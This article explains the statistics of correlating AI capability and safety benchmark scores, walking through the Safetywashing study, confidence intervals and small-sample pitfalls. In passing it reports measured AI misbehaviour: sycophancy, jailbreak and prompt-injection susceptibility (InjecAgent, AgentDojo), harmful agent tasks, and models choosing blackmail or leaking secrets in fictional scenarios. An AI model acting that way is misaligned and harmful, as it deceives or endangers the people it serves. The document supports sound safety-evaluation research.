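# The statistical validity of correlations between capability and safety benchmark scores across AI models

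## How capability and safety scores are correlated across models

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring an AI model's answers. Capability benchmarks measure how well a model performs tasks such as answering exam questions or solving mathematics problems. Safety benchmarks measure other desirable properties, such as refusing harmful requests, treating social groups alike, not simply agreeing with whatever the user believes, or lacking knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

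The properties that safety benchmarks measure can overlap with capability. A model with more knowledge will repeat fewer popular misconceptions, so it may score higher on a truthfulness test even if nobody worked on its honesty. To measure this overlap, researchers score a set of models (the model sample) on several capability benchmarks and a safety benchmark, then correlate the capability and safety results. The correlation is easy to compute but harder to interpret, because the samples are small, many of the models are closely related, and both sets of scores are noisy.

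*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to a large collection of safety benchmarks, and later validity studies cite its result. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. The lead authors work at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

In a hypothetical example, five models each have a capability score and a result on a safety benchmark, which measures the percentage of attacks that trick the model into giving harmful answers. Lower is better on this benchmark, but researchers usually reverse such results before correlating them, so that a higher number always means a safer model. Here, the reversed score is the percentage of attacks that fail.

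| Model | Capability score (x) | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that fail (y) | Rank on x | Rank on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 48% | 52% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 40 | 50% | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 50 | 42% | 58% | 3 | 3 |
| D | 60 | 40% | 60% | 4 | 4 |
| E | 70 | 20% | 80% | 5 | 5 |

Each model is one data point, so even a benchmark with ten thousand questions contributes only five data points to this table.

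The Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The mean capability score is 50 and the mean safety score is 60. Model A scores 20 points below the capability mean and 8 below the safety mean, so it adds (−20) × (−8) = 160 to the numerator of the correlation coefficient, r. Model B adds 100, C and D add nothing, and E adds 400, for a total of 660. The squared deviations sum to 1,000 for capability and 568 for safety, so r = 660 / √568,000 ≈ 0.88. The coefficient runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). If safety were scored as the percentage of attacks that succeed rather than the percentage that fail, the same five models would give −0.88, so the direction of scoring has to be set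 first.

The Spearman correlation, written ρ, is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Where no two models tie, it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Models A and B have swapped places, so their differences are −1 and 1 and the rest are zero. That gives ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

Changing the spacing of the scores without changing their order can change Pearson's r but not Spearman's ρ. If model E resisted 95% of attacks instead of 80%, Pearson's r would fall to 0.83, because the model's point would be further from the line fitted to the other four. Spearman's ρ would stay at 0.90.

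The slope of the fitted line gives the change in safety score associated with each additional point of capability, which neither r nor ρ measures. The slope equals r multiplied by the standard deviation of the safety scores and divided by that of the capability scores. In the example, it is 0.66 points of safety per point of capability. If every safety score were a tenth as far from the mean, the slope would fall to 0.066, but r and ρ would not change.

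### From twelve benchmarks to one capability score

Calculating a correlation requires one capability score per model, but each model has results from many capability tests. Ren and colleagues began with 27 base models, which have had only initial training on large amounts of text, and 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. They analysed the two groups separately. All the models were open for anyone to download and came from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon, Yi, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and DBRX series. The researchers left closed commercial models out of the main analysis, partly because they could not readily obtain the answer probabilities that some of the tests require.

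Every model was tested on 12 capability benchmarks: LogiQA, PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, COPA, MedQA, ARC Challenge, MMLU, MATH, LAMBADA, GSM8K and BBH. These cover logic, common sense, medicine, science, academic knowledge, mathematics and the prediction of missing words. The chat models' scores form a table with a row for each of the 26 models and a column for each benchmark.

The authors then standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, a benchmark with scores from 5% to 80% would outweigh one with scores from 70% to 85%.

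The next step, principal component analysis, replaces the twelve columns with a single weighted sum. Picture each model as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud of points is most stretched out. Its coordinates supply the weights, and a model's position along it is the model's capability score:

$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j w_j^2 = 1$$

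Here z is model i's standardised score on benchmark j, and the weights w maximise the variance of s. For two benchmarks that correlate at 0.8, the component weights them equally and captures (1 + 0.8)/2 = 90% of their combined variance. No weighting captures more than half if the benchmarks are uncorrelated.

The first component captured 70.8% of the variance across the twelve benchmarks for the chat models and 78.3% for the base models. The chat figure is close to what the study's mean correlation of 67.5% between pairs of capability benchmarks implies. With that mean, a plain average of the twelve standardised columns would capture (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70.2%, of the variance. The first component's weighting therefore gained very little over simple averaging, and the capability score is close to a plain average of the benchmarks.

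The appendix describes computing a matrix of Spearman correlations between the benchmarks as an intermediate step in the analysis. In the version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Ren and colleagues explain that they chose Spearman correlations because Pearson correlations are sensitive to outliers. They also note that, with Spearman correlations, the percentage of variance captured refers to variance in ranks.

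Each model's score is relative to the sample, because adding or removing models changes the means and weights used to calculate it. Among the chat models, the average score is zero, and scores range from −7.56 for the half-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 Chat to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct. When the scores were recomputed with GPT-4o included, using ten of the twelve benchmarks, GPT-4o scored clearly higher than every open model in the set.

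### The safety columns and the check against compute

Ren and colleagues then ran the same models on each safety benchmark, reversing the metrics where necessary so that higher scores meant safer models. They computed the Spearman correlation between the capability and safety scores, which they call the "capabilities correlation" (here, "capability correlation"). They also standardised the safety scores, which doesn't affect the result because Spearman's coefficient depends only on rank order.

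The study departed from its standard method in three cases. For vision models, it used accuracy on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet as the capability score. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, it correlated the safety metric with accuracy on the same dataset. For the LMSYS Chatbot Arena leaderboard, it excluded chat models that the leaderboard did not list, so that coefficient is based on fewer than 26 models.

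The authors also did the calculation with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in place of the capability score. When there was no published estimate, they used 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). By that formula, a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens took about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They had estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models.

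The compute figures are only limited evidence against the objection that the capability score merely reflects the choice of tests. Among base models, compute and capability score correlate at 96.5%, so they rank the models almost identically and will have similar correlations with most safety benchmarks.

### What the study found

The study prints its correlation coefficients as percentages, so 78.7% means ρ = 0.787. The share of variance that the two sets of ranks have in common is ρ², or about 62%. The table below gives seven results that span the range. Its last column, for base models, comes from the appendix.

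| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Capability correlation, chat | Compute correlation, chat | Capability correlation, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% | 70.3% |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% | 69.7% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as graded by another model | 78.7% | 79.8% | 64.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 34.2% | 14.1% |
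| GCG attacks | Refusing harmful requests that carry a machine-optimised suffix | −28.4% | −9.2% | −61.5% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% | −92.5% |

A positive correlation means that more capable models tend to score as safer, and a negative one means that they tend to score as less safe. The strongly negative correlation for WMDP was expected because WMDP tests knowledge, and its accuracy was inverted so that knowing less counts as safer.

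*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post, reports that around half of the benchmarks correlate highly with capability. These include tests of human preference, truthfulness and moral knowledge, as well as older robustness tests, which perturb text or collect questions that earlier models got wrong. Most bias benchmarks do not correlate highly with capability, and neither do the jailbreak tests, which try to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

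A safety benchmark's correlation with capability depends on the class of models tested as well as on the benchmark. Ren and colleagues write that their analysis generally does not change markedly when base models replace chat models. That is fair for the top and bottom rows of the table, but much less so for jailbreaks. The GCG correlation more than doubles in magnitude, and the correlation for human-written jailbreaks goes from −31.4% among chat models to −79.2% among base models. The conference version presents this kind of contrast as a finding, stating that chat training can weaken or strengthen the correlation between a safety property and capability.

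Comparing the preprint with the conference version gives some idea of how stable the correlations are. The conference version has 22 chat models and 24 base models, and adds two capability benchmarks, Wikitext and GPQA. For the chat models, the correlation for ETHICS hardly changes, from 82.2% to 0.80, but the correlation for the ambiguous questions of BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, goes from −37.3% to +0.29. Reversed scoring alone cannot explain this change, because the BBQ correlation for base models keeps its sign and roughly its size (30.8% against 0.25). Ren and colleagues warn that the correlations depend on the models and capability benchmarks chosen.

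### How the authors read the numbers

Ren and colleagues offer two comparisons for interpreting coefficients such as 62% or 79%. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college-admission tests designed to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. Among the chat models, pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. They argue that a safety benchmark is not empirically very distinct from capability if it correlates with capability about as strongly as capability benchmarks correlate with each other. They treat correlations below 40% as low.

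These cutoffs are conventions rather than statistical tests. The paper gives no reason for setting the line at 40% rather than 30% or 50%, and correlations between 40% and the high sixties have no settled label. AdvGLUE++, a benchmark of perturbed text, falls in this range at 45.8%. The line also applies to signed values, so strong negative correlations count as low. For example, the paper includes sycophancy among the ethical behaviour benchmarks it describes as having low correlations, but its correlation of −66.8% is as far from zero as that between a typical pair of capability benchmarks.

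The 67.5% comparison is also a little loose, because it describes pairs of single benchmarks, whereas a capability correlation compares a single benchmark with a composite of twelve. The twelve capability benchmarks correlate with their own composite at 83% on average, from 61.5% for MATH to 89.7% for MedQA. These correlations are partly automatic, since each benchmark is part of the composite. ETHICS is not part of it but still correlates with it more strongly than MATH does, which supports the paper's interpretation of ETHICS better than the SAT figure does.

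They also say that a safety benchmark lends itself to safetywashing when it has both a high correlation with capability and a steep slope, so that more capable models score visibly higher. The methods section never defines slope. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* objected that it is confusing to report slope alongside correlation, because once the correlation is known, the slope adds only how widely the scores are spread. The reader suggested reporting the correlation together with the variance of the safety score across models. That seems right, and it would have helped with MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that test for power-seeking, because scores on it barely differ between models.

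Ren and colleagues therefore recommend that every new safety benchmark report its capability correlation. They also ask researchers to design benchmarks whose scores do not rise with capability, and ask developers not to advertise safety gains on benchmarks whose scores do. They say the correlations need regular reassessment as training methods change. The companion post limits the advice to benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise, excluding those that only diagnose whether a model has reached some dangerous level of ability. Whether to publish a correlation is a separate question from how much it can establish about what a benchmark measures.

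The preprint's tables, including those in the appendix, give no confidence intervals, which would show how much the coefficients might vary with a different sample of models. The tables also report no significance tests, although the summary calls some of the negative correlations significant. Readers therefore cannot tell from the tables whether Discrim-Eval's 33.2% differs from zero or is really below the 40% line.

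### Newer models

The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have long since replaced them. The researchers expected their figures to become outdated. In the companion post, they noted that TruthfulQA had seemed less tied to scale when models were weaker, and they predicted that sycophancy would also become more tied to scale. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full procedure on newer models, so the table above is best read as a record of open models at that time. Several later studies address related questions with other methods.

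Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, come closest in scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They sort the benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure, compute Spearman correlations for every pair, and average them within and between concepts, with confidence intervals, rather than building a capability score. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The exceptions were refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests). Desai, Truong and colleagues report that their findings hold separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it. This is some evidence that the entanglement Ren and colleagues described persists in newer models, though it cannot confirm any single coefficient.

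In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) correlated safety measures with capability, which they scored as the average of standardised MMLU and GPQA scores. One safety measure was how often a model avoids blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Its correlation with capability was −0.44 across 21 models from 2024–25 and −0.16 after they enlarged the sample to 40. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation rose from +0.08 with 21 models to +0.34 with 41 (95% interval +0.03 to +0.60). They could not rule out that either change was due to chance.

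Some new benchmarks now report their own correlation with capability, much as Ren and colleagues asked. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, reports a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general capability and concludes that the two are largely decoupled. It measures capability by rating on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. *Safetywashing* lists the same leaderboard among its safety benchmarks, as a test of alignment with human preferences, and reports a capability correlation of 62.1% for it.

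## What the coefficient says about a benchmark

Researchers use capability correlations to support at least four different claims. For example, Ren and colleagues report a coefficient of 81.2% for TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, among 26 chat models. A reader could take that number to mean any of the following:

- Description: among these 26 models, those with higher capability scores mostly rank higher on TruthfulQA too.
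- Redundancy: TruthfulQA measures little that the capability score does not already measure.
- Forecast: models will repeat fewer misconceptions as they become more capable, even if nobody works on the problem.
- Causation: making a model more capable raises its TruthfulQA score.

By itself, a correlation across models establishes only the description, though the other three claims may also be true of TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues make or imply all four. They treat a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark measures capability rather than a distinct safety attribute. They call TruthfulQA performance "highly determined by" capability and compute. They also expect a safety property to improve in more capable models if its benchmark correlates highly with capability.

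### How the coefficient depends on the models

Even as a description, the coefficient holds only for a particular sample of models. Ren and colleagues found that scores on BBQ's ambiguous questions correlate with capability at 30.8% among base models and −37.3% among chat models. For CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model finds stereotyped sentences more likely than versions about another group, the correlation is −31.6% among base models and 28.5% among chat models. More capable base models therefore tend to do better on BBQ's ambiguous questions and worse on CrowS-Pairs, while the opposite is true of chat models.

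Sampling error could account for part of these reversals. With 26 or 27 models, the usual approximation gives each of the four coefficients a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, although the interval for BBQ among chat models barely does. These two benchmarks also stand out because their signs changed, and a few signs will change by chance in tables with dozens of rows.

Jailbreak tests provide better evidence that the correlation depends on the class of models. Ren and colleagues tested harmful requests in six categories, both directly and with three kinds of jailbreak. In all 24 combinations, the correlation is closer to zero among chat models than among base models. The same models appear in every combination, so the results are not independent, but the pattern is much more consistent than the two sign changes. It probably arises because base models have not been trained to refuse,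 so their scores mostly reflect whether they can produce a harmful answer.

Adding newer models can also change the coefficient. In Wang and colleagues' original sample of 21 models, the correlation between capability and the avoidance of blackmail or leaks is −0.44, compared with +0.07 among the 19 models added in the enlarged sample. The uncertainty is large here too, with a 95% interval of −0.25 to +0.78 for the change in the coefficient from the original sample to the enlarged one.

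A benchmark's correlation with capability also depends on how the benchmark is scored. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions show unsafe behaviour, and Wang and colleagues scored the same 20 models' answers in several ways. The main score, F1, which rewards a model for catching unsafe records and penalises false alarms, correlates with MMLU at +0.76. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly clears, correlates at only +0.16.

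TruthfulQA has a similar gap when models write their own answers. Among the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, truthfulness alone correlates with capability at 32.8%. The correlation rises to 72.9% when truthfulness is multiplied by an informativeness score, which stops "I have no comment" from earning full marks. A complete description of a correlation therefore names the benchmark, the scoring rule and the model sample.

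### When a benchmark is redundant

Two question-answering datasets, GPQA and QuALITY, have correlations with capability of 77.7% and 88.8%. Ren and colleagues describe them as a "construct redundancy" for capability and warn of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two measures differ because they have different names.

A rank correlation of 0.8 between a safety benchmark and capability scores leaves 36% of the variance in the safety ranks unexplained. The benchmark is redundant only if this remainder contains nothing useful, but the correlation alone cannot show whether the remainder is noise or the safety property. One way to investigate is to check whether the benchmark correlates more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same safety property.

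Desai and colleagues did this for individual benchmarks by taking a benchmark's average correlation with tests of a rival concept, ignoring signs, and subtracting its average correlation with tests of its own concept. For BBQ accuracy, the difference between reasoning and bias was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy behaves more like a reasoning test than a bias test. This may be because a model can miss BBQ questions through either prejudice or poor reasoning. For example, one question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, had the opposite result, with differences between −0.62 and −0.52 against three capability concepts.

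Desai and colleagues also found that bias benchmarks often agree poorly with one another, which weakens the BBQ result. BBQ accuracy could correlate more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests simply because the bias tests have little in common.

Their analysis of individual answers avoids this problem. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that gives every AI system a single ability, and another that gives it a separate ability on each benchmark. They then compared how well the two models predicted answers left out of the fitting, using AUC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. Separate abilities improved AUC by 0.012 for an ethics benchmark paired with a capability benchmark, the same as for pairs of capability benchmarks. For refusal paired with over-refusal, the improvement was 0.062. These results are good evidence for the redundancy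 claim about ethics benchmarks, and a single capability correlation does not contain that evidence.

A benchmark that is redundant for one purpose can also be useful for another. The Brier score measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the correct answers, so it combines accuracy with calibration. Among chat models, its correlation with accuracy on MMLU is 95.5%, which means it adds almost nothing to a ranking of different models. But Ren and colleagues note that it may still isolate calibration when researchers compare calibration methods on a single model.

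A low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark measures safety, since random scores would also have a correlation of about zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not necessarily reflect on a benchmark's quality.

### Correlation and slope

A forecast also requires the slope of the fitted line, b, which is related to Pearson's r by

$$r = b\,\frac{s_x}{s_y}$$

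where s_x and s_y are the standard deviations of the capability and safety scores.

Suppose that capability scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The table compares two hypothetical safety benchmarks.

| Benchmark | r | Standard deviation of safety scores | Slope | Safety gain for 20 more points of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.3 points | 0.0285 | 0.6 points |
| Q | 0.35 | 15 points | 0.525 | 10.5 points |

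Q has a low correlation with capability by the 40% cutoff of Ren and colleagues, yet its scores rise about 18 times as much as P's for the same gain in capability. P's correlation is nearly perfect, but P's scores probably rise too little to matter.

For TruthfulQA, Ren and colleagues report a correlation of 69.7% and a slope of 30.8 for base models, and a correlation of 81.2% and a slope of 38.2 for chat models. The paper does not give the units of the slopes. They cannot be percentage points per unit of the published capability scores, because the chat models' scores span 12.4 units, which would imply a gain of more than 470 points. If Ren and colleagues rescaled the capability axis to run from 0 to 1, the chat slope would mean a substantial gain of about 38 points between the weakest model and the strongest.

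In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a co-author said the team had focused on correlations to have a standardised measure for every benchmark, and agreed with a reader who had proposed reporting the variance of scores across models instead of the slope. If scores barely vary between weak and strong models, a safety technique will usually produce a visible improvement by comparison, even if the correlation is high.

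Low variance can also arise simply because most models score near the maximum. On MoralChoice, a test of moral beliefs, most models scored around 100%, so its 46.7% correlation with capability among chat models mostly reflects the order of models that are nearly tied.

### From past models to future ones

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* predicts that safety issues that correlate highly with capability "will shrink in importance" as capability improves. This assumes that future training methods will preserve the correlation. The post acknowledges in a footnote that correlations can change, and that a benchmark may not capture how a safety property could diverge from capability.

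New training methods can also shift the scores of a whole class of models without much affecting the correlation. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, but its correlation with accuracy was low in both groups, so the correlations alone would not have revealed the deterioration.

A reader of the post raised the more basic objection that the correlation reflects how AI has progressed to date more than any property of the benchmark. Newer models tend to be more capable, and they may also have had more safety training because their developers had more safety research to draw on. Safety scores would then rise alongside capability even if greater capability did not make models safer. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their newest models, the strongly negative correlation for WMDP could become positive.

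The reader also pointed out that researchers could lower a benchmark's correlation by including more models with heavy safety training. The scores of the five hypothetical models in the table at the start of the previous section have a Pearson correlation of 0.88. Adding one weak model with heavy safety training, which has a capability score of 30 and resists 85% of attacks, lowers the correlation to 0.20 without any change to the benchmark.

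A co-author accepted much of this, replying that correlations do not show an intrinsic or causal connection between capability and a safety benchmark, and that the authors do not claim the correlations will persist in more capable models or in models with new safety techniques. The co-author defended the correlations as a practical starting point for working out which safety issues will persist as models grow, and said the method makes most sense among models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even within one model family.

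This position is reasonable but much weaker than the post's statement that correlated problems "will shrink in importance". The forecast is justified only as a conditional estimate that, if developers keep using similar training methods, a safety score with a high correlation and a substantial slope will probably keep rising until it approaches the benchmark's maximum. That estimate may help a funder choose between projects, but it is not a reason to stop measuring the safety property.

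Staying within one class of models, as advised, leaves very few data points. Wang and colleagues calculated separate correlations for six developers with four to eight models each. For avoidance of blackmail or leaks, these ranged from +0.71 for Anthropic's five models to −1.00 for Mistral's four. A developer's models are not quite a class in the co-author's sense, since their training can differ. Still, coefficients from such small groups are too unstable to show whether the relation differs between developers.

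### Confounding by release date

The reader's objection is an example of confounding, in which a third factor affects both variables and so produces a correlation between them. Release date can stand in for many such factors, including larger training runs and better safety training.

Suppose developers release four models a year for three years. Each year, larger training runs raise capability scores by 15 points, while separate safety teams raise safety scores by 10 points. The table gives each model's capability score followed by its safety score.

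| Release year | Two less capable models | Two more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | (35, 46) and (35, 54) | (45, 46) and (45, 54) |
| 2024 | (50, 56) and (50, 64) | (60, 56) and (60, 64) |
| 2025 | (65, 66) and (65, 74) | (75, 66) and (75, 74) |

Within any year, the more capable models have the same safety scores as the less capable ones, so the correlation is zero, but across all twelve models it is 0.83. The fitted line has a slope of 0.57, which would suggest that 10 more points of capability bring 5.7 more points of safety, although in this example they bring none.

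Of the four claims, the descriptive one is true here, since models with higher capability scores tend to have higher safety scores. The redundancy claim is false, because the safety benchmark detects the effects of the safety teams' work, and capability tests would not show whether that work had stopped. The forecast will be right as long as the safety teams keep improving their methods, but the reasoning behind it is wrong. The causal claim is false by construction.

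Conversely, if greater capability made models less safe, steady improvements in safety training could hide the effect and leave a correlation near zero.

Capability scores do vary with release date in real data. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic and other benchmarks for frontier AI, reduced the scores to a few underlying factors. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in models' positions on the leading factor (R² = 0.505). Adjusting the benchmarks for release date lowered that factor's share of their common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, so most of the common pattern remained. The study's figures cover only capability. For release date to confound a correlation between capability and safety, safety scores must also change over time for reasons other than capability.

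The problem may be less severe in the sample of Ren and colleagues than in samples that span several generations of models. Eight of their 26 chat models belong to the Qwen-1.5 series and range from 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters. Their capability scores run from −7.56 to 2.46, about four-fifths of the range in the whole sample. Much of the spread in capability therefore comes from differences in size within one version of one series, rather than from differences between old and new models. This makes a causal reading of the TruthfulQA result more plausible, especially since a model with more knowledge has an obvious advantage on that test. But the paper does not report the correlation within the Qwen series, and its models also differ in other ways.

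Factors other than capability can have large effects on safety. Wang and colleagues found three models with similar capability scores that avoided blackmail or leaks at very different rates: 99% of decisions for OpenAI's o3-mini, 70% for xAI's Grok-4.3 and 19% for DeepSeek-V3. A causal claim requires a comparison that varies capability while holding these other factors fixed, which a correlation across existing models does not do.

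## Small samples and confidence intervals

The hypothetical models A to E have a Pearson correlation of 0.88 between capability and resistance to attacks. Five other models would have given a different, perhaps very different, coefficient. A confidence interval shows how far a sample's coefficient may plausibly lie from the true correlation, meaning the correlation across the population of models that the sample represents.

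### From a coefficient to an interval

Adding and subtracting two standard errors works badly for r, because the spread of r depends on the unknown true correlation, θ. If the scores are normally distributed and the number of models, n, is large, the standard deviation of r across samples is about (1 − θ²)/√n. With 26 models, that is 0.20 if θ is 0 and 0.07 if θ is 0.8.

The statistician Ronald Fisher solved this by finding a function g of r whose spread does not depend on θ. A smooth function multiplies small deviations by its slope, so the standard deviation of g(r) is about g′(θ)(1 − θ²)/√n. The θ terms cancel if g′(θ) = 1/(1 − θ²), and integrating that slope gives Fisher's transformation:

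$$z = \operatorname{artanh}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

The n − 3 comes from a more exact calculation for small samples. To get a 95% interval, researchers transform r to z, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and convert both endpoints back to r with the inverse function, tanh.

For models A to E, z is 1.36 and the standard error is 1/√2, or 0.71. The interval for z runs from −0.03 to 2.74, which converts to a correlation between −0.03 and 0.99. These five models are therefore too few to rule out a true correlation of zero, even though their points lie close to a rising line.

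Ranks need a small correction. For Spearman's ρ, Douglas Bonett and Thomas Wright proposed keeping Fisher's transformation but using a larger standard error:

$$\text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho^2/2}{n-3}}$$

The two formulas agree when ρ is zero. At ρ = 0.8, the Bonett–Wright standard error is 15% larger.

Ren and colleagues report correlations of 78.7% for MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, and 33.2% for Discrim-Eval, a test of equal treatment. The table gives a confidence interval for each, assuming that the 26 chat models are independent.

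| Step | MT-Bench | Discrim-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.787 | 0.332 |
| z = artanh(ρ) | 1.064 | 0.345 |
| Standard error | 0.239 | 0.214 |
| 95% interval for z | 0.596 to 1.531 | −0.075 to 0.765 |
| 95% interval for ρ | 0.53 to 0.91 | −0.07 to 0.64 |

The confidence intervals for MT-Bench's "high" correlation and Discrim-Eval's "low" one overlap between 0.53 and 0.64. Discrim-Eval's true correlation could be zero or well above the 40% line. MT-Bench's whole interval lies above 40%, but it extends below the 67.5% average for pairs of capability benchmarks, so the data do not show that MT-Bench correlates with capability as strongly as capability benchmarks correlate with each other.

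Two correlations can differ even when their confidence intervals overlap. The difference between the two z values is 0.72, with a standard error of √(0.239² + 0.214²), or 0.32, if the two estimates are independent. A gap of 2.2 standard errors is fairly good evidence that MT-Bench correlates more strongly with capability than Discrim-Eval does. An exact test would also account for the correlation between the two benchmarks, since both sets of scores come from the same models.

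The next table gives intervals for samples of different sizes.

| Number of models | Interval if the sample ρ is 0 | Interval if the sample ρ is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.75 to 0.75 | −0.22 to 0.96 |
| 12 | −0.57 to 0.57 | 0.14 to 0.92 |
| 18 | −0.47 to 0.47 | 0.29 to 0.89 |
| 26 | −0.39 to 0.39 | 0.39 to 0.87 |
| 53 | −0.27 to 0.27 | 0.51 to 0.83 |
| 100 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| 385 | −0.10 to 0.10 | 0.64 to 0.75 |

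Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many models. Estimating a correlation near zero to within ±0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 385 models, the solution to 1.96/√(n − 3) = artanh(0.1). Desai and colleagues had 53, about a seventh of that. These intervals are also too narrow when some models are related, because related models provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

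### Why the bootstrap fails with very few models

Many studies calculate the confidence interval with a bootstrap instead of a formula. A computer draws n models with replacement from the sample of n, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the correlation. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the coefficients form the interval. This method does not assume that the scores follow a normal distribution.

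With a few dozen models, bootstrap intervals and those from the Bonett–Wright formula are sometimes close. For the correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance across 41 models, Wang and colleagues give a bootstrap interval of +0.03 to +0.60, and the formula gives +0.03 to +0.59. The intervals differ more for the correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks across 21 models, where the bootstrap gives −0.85 to +0.09 and the formula gives −0.74 to +0.01. The wider interval is probably safer, since the formula assumes a more regular scatter than these scores may have.

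With very few models, the bootstrap can produce confidence intervals that are much too narrow, because no resample can contain a kind of model that the original sample missed. When the sample has seven models, a resample contains only 4.6 different ones on average, and only 1,716 different resamples are possible.

The four Mistral models in the same study are the extreme case, with a correlation of −1.00. Any resample with at least two different models also gives −1.00, because the two rankings remain exactly reversed. The bootstrap interval would therefore have zero width, wrongly suggesting that four models are enough to determine the correlation exactly. Fisher's formula doesn't give a usable interval either, because artanh(−1) is infinite.

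Four models can appear in 24 different orders on a safety benchmark. One of these orders matches the capability ranking and another reverses it, so unrelated scores would give a rank correlation of 1 or −1 one time in twelve.

### A trade-off that disappeared

Wang and colleagues encountered the small-sample problem in their audit of four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. They asked whether a developer choosing between models could use one benchmark's score in place of another's.

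The four benchmarks test different things:

- R-Judge asks a model to identify unsafe behaviour in records of an agent's actions.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads.
- AgentDojo tests the same weakness in a simulated workplace.
- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks with several steps.

The researchers ran each benchmark's official code on up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024–25. To measure capability, they tested the models on 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions under a single protocol instead of using the developers' published scores.

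Some models could not complete every test, so InjecAgent has scores for 22 models, R-Judge for 21, AgentHarm for 19 and AgentDojo for only five. Eighteen models have scores on all of the first three. The researchers had hoped to check InjecAgent against AgentDojo, but with five models the correlation would reach the usual 5% significance level only if both benchmarks ranked the models in exactly the same or exactly the opposite order.

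In an early comparison of seven models, specificity on R-Judge (the share of harmless records that a model clears) had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which suggested a trade-off between the two. Cautious models may refuse harmful tasks but also flag harmless records as unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B fits this explanation, with the highest AgentHarm safety of the 18 models (0.89) and a specificity of just 0.04, but OpenAI's o3-mini does not, with an AgentHarm safety of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.97.

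Across all 18 models, the correlation was +0.02, and the trade-off did not reappear under any of the four ways of scoring R-Judge. The researchers then drew random groups of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, either positive or negative.

Unrelated scores would produce such correlations about as often as the audit's random groups did. Seven models can be ranked in 5,040 orders, and 1,344 of those, or 27%, have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction with a given ranking. About 14% reach 0.64. The comparison is rough because groups drawn from the same 18 models vary less than fresh samples would. Even so, a correlation of −0.64 from seven models is weak evidence of a trade-off.

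With seven models, the confidence interval for the correlation is −0.95 to +0.31, which includes the correlation later found with 18 models. The interval for the larger sample is −0.45 to +0.48, which no longer supports a trade-off but doesn't show that the two scores are unrelated. When one developer at a time was left out, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39.

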